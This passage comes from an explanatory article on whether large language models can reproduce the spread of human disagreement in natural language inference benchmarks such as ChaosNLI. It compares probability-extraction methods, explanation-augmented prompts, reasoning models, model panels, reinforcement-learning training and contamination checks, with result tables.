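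Training BERT further on about 55,500 of these converted ratings worsened its Jensen-Shannon distance on SNLI from 0.238 to 0.283 but improved it on MNLI from 0.335 to 0.284. When Meissner and colleagues removed ratings below 5% or above 97%, the distances fell to 0.230 on SNLI and 0.223 on MNLI. The MNLI figure is better than the 0.262 they got with five votes per pair, so probability ratings can help even with a crude conversion. A more direct test would use each annotator's probabilities for all three labels, which neither UNLI nor LiveNLI collected.

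## Can large language models reproduce the spread of human judgements?

Kohli's best classifiers learned from more than 200,000 human votes. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, can answer an NLI question without that training. If its answers varied as people's do, researchers could estimate the label distribution for a new sentence pair without asking a hundred people. But an LLM normally gives one answer, so researchers first need a way to get a distribution from it.

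### Three ways to get a distribution

The most common method uses first-token probabilities. An LLM writes text in small units called tokens, and before each one it calculates a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers turn the NLI pair into a multiple-choice question with options A, B and C, then read the scores of those three letters for the first token of the answer.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing the Big through the Small*, converted the scores into probabilities in two ways, by dividing each score by the sum of all three and by applying softmax with a temperature of 20. The table uses invented scores of 20, 18 and 16 to show how much the choice of formula matters.

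| Formula | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Softmax, temperature 20 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Score divided by the sum | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Only the first row reflects how often the model would write each letter. The same model can look very sure or almost undecided, depending on the formula. Dividing by the sum has another flaw, because adding 10 to all three scores would change the result to 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 without changing what the model writes.

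LLMs also tend to favour certain letters, such as A, whichever label they stand for. Chen and colleagues reduced this bias by averaging over all six ways of assigning the labels to the letters.

A second method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The model must choose its words partly at random, because otherwise it would give the same answer every time and every pair would appear unanimous. If the model answers with a single letter, the counts approach the softmax probabilities at the chosen temperature, so repeated sampling adds little except noise. It can add information when the model reasons in writing first, because separate runs may reach different conclusions. By the earlier approximation for sampling error, reducing the noise to 0.01 nats takes about 100 runs.

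Researchers can also ask the model to write down probabilities. This works even when a company keeps its model's internal scores private, but the wording of the prompt can distort the answer. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for three probabilities that add up to 1. They asked how probable each relationship is, not how many people would choose it. A model could correctly give entailment 0% because the hypothesis does not strictly follow, even though most readers would accept it. They also defined entailment as a hypothesis that "logically follows", whereas ChaosNLI's annotators judged whether a statement was "definitely correct".

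### An early negative result

In 2023, Lee, An and Thorne published one of the first tests of large language models on ChaosNLI, *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* They found that the models largely failed to capture human disagreement, a result Chen and colleagues summarise as poor alignment with the human distributions.

Google's Flan-T5, one of the models, had a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.260 on the MNLI part and 0.231 on the SNLI part, according to Wu and colleagues. The MNLI score beats a uniform guess (0.302) and all nine unadjusted classifiers that Nie and colleagues tested. But Zhou and colleagues reached 0.202 with RoBERTa, an older kind of model, which they re-calibrated using one fitted number. So Flan-T5's probabilities contained some information about disagreement, though less than researchers could already get with simpler methods.

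### Putting people's explanations in the prompt

Chen and colleagues tried giving the model more information. They took 341 MNLI pairs from VariErr, a dataset in which four annotators explained their labels, and compared the LLM's distribution for each pair with the 100 votes in ChaosNLI. They tested two open models, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and Meta's Llama 3 70B.

The prompt showed the four explanations as "comments" on the pair. In one version, the researchers added the label each person had chosen, because the models sometimes misinterpreted the explanations. For example, a comment that the text does "not mention" something supports the label "neutral", but a model might treat it as evidence for "contradiction". The researchers either showed all four comments together and averaged the results over the 24 possible orders, or showed one comment at a time and averaged the results.

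The table gives the better arrangement for each model, with softmax at a temperature of 20:

| Source of the distribution | KL divergence | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.364 | 0.307 |
| VariErr's labels | 3.604 | 0.282 |
| MNLI's five votes | 1.242 | 0.281 |
| Mixtral, pair only | 0.434 | 0.292 |
| Mixtral, with explanations and labels | 0.217 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3, pair only | 0.231 | 0.245 |
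| Llama 3, with explanations and labels | 0.212 | 0.232 |

The explanations halved Mixtral's KL divergence but barely helped Llama 3, which started with a much better score. Both models came closer to the distribution of the 100 votes than the few human labels alone did. But this comparison favours the models, because KL divergence heavily penalises a label with no votes. Smoothing the human labels first would make the comparison fairer.

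Re-calibrated RoBERTa is a more demanding comparison. It had a KL of 0.187 on a larger set of MNLI pairs, using votes on only 100 other pairs and no human judgements on the pairs it was tested on. The LLMs did slightly worse, even though they had four judgements with explanations for every pair.

It is also unclear whether the method saves work. VariErr's four annotators spent about 40 hours each on 500 pairs, or 19 minutes per pair in total. A hundred ChaosNLI votes for one pair, at 10 to 13 seconds each, take 17 to 22 minutes. The VariErr annotators probably spent part of their time judging the explanations afterwards, which this method does not need, but writing explanations clearly takes a long time.

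### Letting the model write the explanations

In a follow-up, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, replaced the human explanations with ones that the LLM had written:

1. Ask the LLM for every explanation it can give for each of the three labels.
2. For each label, keep as many explanations as there are human votes for it. If three people chose entailment, one neutral and one contradiction, keep three, one and one.
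3. Put these explanations in the prompt and read the first-token scores as before.

Step 2 still needs human labels for every pair, either four from VariErr or five from MNLI. The researchers also tested a version without human labels, which kept one explanation for each label. The results below cover the same 341 pairs. Llama 3's scores here differ from those in the last table because they come from dividing the raw scores by their sum.

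| Explanations in the prompt | Human labels per pair | KL, Llama 3 | KL, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.259 | 0.265 |
| Written by people | 4 | 0.238 | 0.187 |
| Written by the model, guided by VariErr's labels | 4 | 0.234 | 0.192 |
| Written by the model, guided by MNLI's labels | 5 | 0.242 | – |
| Written by the model, one for each label | 0 | 0.295 | 0.252 |

The model's explanations worked about as well as people's when human labels guided the selection. Without those labels, Llama 3 did worse than with no explanations, and GPT-4o improved only a little. Most of the benefit therefore depends on knowing which labels a few people chose. GPT-4o's best KL divergence equals that of re-calibrated RoBERTa.

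The content of the explanations also matters. When Chen and colleagues replaced the explanations with ones written for other sentence pairs but supporting the same labels, the model distributions moved away from the human ones and no longer resembled them in shape.

The explanations did not have to be convincing, though. One annotator checked 1,581 of Llama 3's explanations for 100 pairs and approved those that were faithful to the text and gave relevant support for a label. Prompts with the rejected explanations gave a KL of 0.237 to 0.239, compared with 0.240 to 0.241 for the approved ones. The difference is too small to show that rejected explanations work better, and it depends on one annotator's judgement. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rejected explanations were more varied and so covered more points of view.

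### Training small classifiers on the output

A distribution from an LLM could also serve as a soft label for training a smaller model. Chen and colleagues further trained a RoBERTa-base classifier, which had already been trained on MNLI, on distributions for the 341 pairs and tested it on 629 other MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI.

The published KL divergences for this test are too low by a factor of three. Cross-entropy should equal KL plus the entropy of the human judgements, which is about 0.74 nats here, and the published numbers satisfy this only if KL is tripled. The software probably averaged over the three labels instead of summing. The table gives corrected figures, along with a weighted F1 score for choosing the majority label (1 is perfect).

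| Training distributions for the 341 pairs | KL on test pairs | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI's 100 votes | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| MNLI's five votes | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| VariErr's labels | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3, no explanations | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3, own explanations guided by MNLI's labels | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, no explanations | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, human explanations | 0.24 | 0.62 |

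RoBERTa reached the same KL divergence whether it learned directly from MNLI's five votes per item or from distributions that Llama 3 produced with the help of those votes, but the Llama 3 distributions gave a higher F1 score. Of the LLM methods, GPT-4o with human explanations gave the lowest KL divergence, though 100 human votes per item did better still.

On harder sentences, training on an LLM's distributions added almost nothing. ANLI is a test whose writers kept trying new hypotheses until a classifier got one wrong. On its first part, RoBERTa scored 0.41 after training on distributions that Llama 3 produced using VariErr's labels as a guide, and 0.40 after training on VariErr's labels alone.

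A low distance to the human votes did not guarantee good training data. In the earlier study, Chen and colleagues found that Mixtral's distributions were about as close to the votes as Llama 3's, but classifiers trained on them had lower F1 scores. They recommend also checking the distance correlation, which measures whether pairs with similar human distributions also have similar model distributions. With explanations and labels, Llama 3 scored 0.80 and Mixtral 0.71. A uniform guess scores 0, even though its KL divergence is reasonably low. This check is useful because many of Llama 3's distributions were close to uniform and differed only slightly from pair to pair, though in the right directions.

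### Does reasoning bring models closer to people?

Many newer LLMs write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This helps with problems that have one solution, but it could hurt here if the reasoning talks the model out of a reasonable minority answer. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, published in January 2026, Chen and colleagues tested seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI. They read the first-token scores before any reasoning and again after it. These are the results for the MNLI part, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

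| Model | Divergence before | Divergence after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 0.093 | 0.080 | 0.688 | 0.644 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama 70B version) | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.666 | 0.689 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 32B version) | 0.080 | 0.072 | 0.734 | 0.672 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.088 | 0.082 | 0.614 | 0.609 |
| GLM-Z1 32B | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.670 | 0.640 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.705 | 0.614 |
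| gpt-oss-20b | 0.095 | 0.077 | 0.437 | 0.672 |

Reasoning lowered the divergence in 19 of 21 cases, which covered seven models on each of the three parts of ChaosNLI. The two exceptions were Seed-OSS on MNLI and on SNLI. Accuracy rose for every model on SNLI and αNLI but fell for five of the seven on MNLI.

A model's predicted distribution can move closer to the human one while its accuracy falls. Suppose people split 55–45 between two labels and the model's prediction moves from 90–10 to 45–55. Its top label no longer matches the majority's, but its total variation distance from the human distribution has dropped from 0.35 to 0.10.

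The improvements are small, however. Several of these models started near the score of a uniform guess (at least 0.091) and ended only a little below it.

### Swapping the reasoning between models

To find out where the improvement came from, Chen and colleagues gave each model the reasoning texts that the others had written. Every combination of a reader (the model that answers) and a text source has an average score on the dataset, which the researchers split into parts:

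score = overall average + effect of the reader + effect of the text + remainder

They then calculated how much of the variation between scores came from each part. For example, if all seven models reached 64% accuracy with Qwen's texts and 69% with Llama's, the text would explain all of the variation.

| Score | Explained by the text | Explained by the reader | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy | 99.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
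| MNLI divergence | 8.7% | 83.3% | 8.1% |
| MNLI ranking of the labels | 13.1% | 71.1% | 15.7% |
| SNLI accuracy | 98.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| SNLI divergence | 22.2% | 67.7% | 10.1% |
| αNLI accuracy | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| αNLI divergence | 15.2% | 76.9% | 7.9% |

The reasoning text explains almost all the variation in accuracy because it usually ends by stating an answer, which whichever model reads it then gives. When the researchers cut the MNLI texts short, the first eight-tenths explained 38% of the variation in accuracy and the first nine-tenths explained 65%, compared with 99.5% for the full texts. The probability left for the other labels depends mostly on the model reading the text.

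The 8.7% measures how much the seven sources of text differ in their effect, not how much reasoning affects the distribution overall. If all seven helped equally, the text would explain 0% of the variation, even if every model did much better with a text than without one. Nearly every combination of reader and text did lower the divergence. The percentages also describe averages over a whole dataset, so they cannot show how a text changes the distribution for a particular pair.

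The scale of the reader's raw scores could explain some of its influence, since a model with widely spaced scores will look more confident under a given formula. Scale is probably not the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues found the same pattern after switching to ordinary softmax. On SNLI and MNLI, the ranking of the labels, which does not depend on scale, also varied mainly with the reader.

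### Nine models as a panel of annotators

If one model gives too narrow a range of answers, several different models together might come closer to the human range. Kohli (2026) tested this in May in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model gave a one-word answer for each of 1,000 MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI, and Kohli compared the distribution of the nine votes with that of the 100 human votes.

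| Human disagreement (entropy) | Pairs | Mean total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 334 | 0.192 |
| Middle third | 333 | 0.261 |
| Highest third | 333 | 0.345 |

The panel was furthest from people on the pairs that people disagreed about most. Some of this would happen with any nine voters. Nine people drawn at random would be 0.107 away from the true shares on average if the population splits 80–20, and 0.174 away if it splits 50–40–10. Sampling noise could therefore account for a little under half of the panel's rise from 0.192 to 0.345, but the panel's distances are well above those of nine random people.

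The main problem is that the models agree with each other too often. All nine gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, but at least 80% of the human annotators agreed on only 179. If people split 80–20 on a pair, nine people chosen at random would all give the same label 13% of the time. With a 60–40 split, they would do so 1% of the time.

Kohli measures this with the effective number of independent votes:

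n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models, and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, where an error is any answer that differs from the human majority. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. By the same measure, samples of ten human votes were equivalent to about 5.8 votes.

Using models from different companies hardly helped. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the sampling temperature to 0.5 all left the effective number between 2.1 and 2.2. Asking the models to reason first lowered it to 1.9. This is compatible with the small improvements from reasoning in the January study, because a panel's result depends only on each model's final answer, while first-token scores also include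 the probabilities of the other answers.

All nine models came out before 2026, so a panel of newer ones might behave differently.

### Training a language model on the votes

The methods so far leave the LLM unchanged. SHALA-LLM, published in June 2026, trains it on human label distributions. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a fairly small open model, on 65% of the SNLI and MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, about 2,000 pairs with 100 votes each.

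They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For each pair, the model writes four sets of percentages. Each receives the reward

reward = w × (1 − JS distance)

where the distance is between the percentages and the human votes, and w is the entropy of the votes divided by its maximum. The weight w is meant to make the model learn more from disputed pairs.

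| Version | JS distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Trained on majority labels | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Trained on vote shares, without w | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| Trained on vote shares, with w | 0.181 | 76.8% |

Training on majority labels made the model more accurate but moved its predictions further from the human distributions. The reward in that version was the probability given to the majority label, so the best strategy was always to give one label 100%. The paper's headline result, a 62.1% reduction in distance from the human distributions, is relative to this version. Compared with the untrained model, the reduction is 51.7%.

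The benefit of the weight w is doubtful. The training method does not use the rewards directly. It subtracts the average reward of the four answers and divides by their standard deviation. All four answers concern the same pair, so they have the same w. If s is an answer's unweighted reward, s̄ the average and σ the standard deviation, then

(w × s − w × s̄) / (w × σ) = (s − s̄) / σ

The weight w cancels out, so it matters only through a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and on unanimous pairs, where w is 0 and the model learns nothing. Wu and colleagues ran each version once, so the drop from 0.192 to 0.181 could easily be due to chance. Training on vote shares produces the large improvement, which agrees with what Kohli and others found for ordinary classifiers.

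The trained LLM's distance was 0.173 on MNLI and 0.191 on SNLI. Wu and colleagues list 0.197 and 0.181 for the method of Zhou and colleagues, so the LLM did better on MNLI and worse on SNLI, even though it learned from far more human votes. The comparison is rough because the test pairs were different.

The paper also gives an example in which the premise is that economists got tired of clever analyses and turned to data collection, and the hypothesis is that they got tired of both. People split 45% entailment, 17% neutral and 38% contradiction. The untrained model assigned 100% to contradiction, and its reasoning included only one valid interpretation. The trained model listed several interpretations and assigned about 20% to entailment, 50% to neutral and 30% to contradiction.

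That improves the total variation distance from 0.62 to 0.33, but a uniform guess would have scored 0.16. In its reasoning, the model also describes the probability of contradiction as "high" and that of neutral as "moderate", yet it assigns neutral the higher probability. A model can evidently learn to write about multiple interpretations and still estimate poorly how many people hold each.

### Predicting four known annotators

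The LeWiDi-2025 competition set a narrower task. The VariErr dataset has only four annotators, and systems could use each one's earlier answers. Teams had to predict the share of annotators who chose each label, each annotator's labels, or both. In one example from Leonardelli and colleagues, the premise is "yeah i can believe that" and the hypothesis is "I agree with what you said." Two annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral.

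The table shows the five best systems for predicting the shares on VariErr, with two simple baselines. Lower scores are better. The first score is the Manhattan distance adapted for multiple labels, and the second is the error rate for individual annotators.

| System | Method | Shares | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| twinhter | BERT-based model trained on each text together with an annotator | 0.233 | 0.124 |
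| Uncertain Mis(Takes) | Conflict between 128 LLM explanations per pair | 0.308 | – |
| BoN Appetite | Several LLM outputs combined | 0.356 | 0.272 |
| DeMeVa | LLM shown ten examples from each annotator | 0.382 | 0.228 |
| Opt-ICL | Fine-tuned LLM shown many examples from each annotator | 0.449 | 0.270 |
| Most frequent answer | Baseline | 0.595 | 0.345 |
| Random answer | Baseline | 0.676 | 0.497 |

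The organisers treated the top two systems as tied on shares because the difference between them was not statistically significant. Opt-ICL won the overall competition, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and NLI, and DeMeVa came second. But on VariErr, a system built on BERT, a much older kind of model, predicted individual annotators significantly better than either.

Opt-ICL found that examples of an annotator's past answers brought large gains. BoN Appetite found that sampling several outputs and averaging them or taking a vote reliably helped. Picking the single best output, which works well in mathematics, did not bring the same benefit here, and it also discards the differences between outputs.

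Leonardelli and colleagues report that twinhter, DeMeVa and Opt-ICL all used the annotators' written explanations. An explanation often reveals the label, so a system given the explanation for a test pair has an easier task than a system given only the sentences.

### Had the models already seen the answers?

SNLI, MNLI and ChaosNLI have been online for years, and companies train LLMs on huge amounts of web text. Kohli even chose the words "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" for the panel's prompt because LLMs have learned them from NLI benchmarks.

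Chen and colleagues knew of no concrete evidence that the training data for Mixtral or Llama 3 included MNLI or ChaosNLI, but they could not rule it out because the developers did not release that data. They cite a test by other researchers that found no sign of XNLI, a multilingual dataset derived from MNLI, in two related models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, but this is only indirect evidence. VariErr's explanations came out after both Mixtral and Llama 3, so they could not have been in either model's training data. Models from 2025 and 2026 could have been trained on VariErr too.

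A model that had memorised the gold labels from its training data would be accurate but overconfident, so its predictions would be further from the human distribution. One that had memorised ChaosNLI's vote counts should match them almost exactly. No model tested without training on the votes came near the estimated human bound of 0.070 on MNLI, so large-scale recall of the counts looks unlikely. Partial recall could still have made some scores better than they would be on new text.

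Riedler and colleagues collected new human judgements for 225 SNLI pairs and compared them with the first-token probabilities of 13 open models that accept both text and images, from the Gemma 3, InternVL3.5, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, Molmo 2 and Qwen3-VL families. The new judgements make this a cleaner test because the models could not have memorised them, although the sentences and gold labels were old.

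On the text versions, the average Jensen-Shannon distance between the model and human distributions ranged from 0.244 for InternVL3.5-4B to 0.377 for Qwen3-VL-2B. Some of that distance is unavoidable with five votes per pair. Riedler and colleagues measured human uncertainty by the entropy of the votes and by people's confidence ratings. The models' entropy was only weakly related to it, with a median correlation of 0.235 across the two measures. When a photo replaced the caption, the distance increased for every model, to between 0.426 and 0.593, and the median correlation fell to 0.147. These models are small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better on the same pairs.
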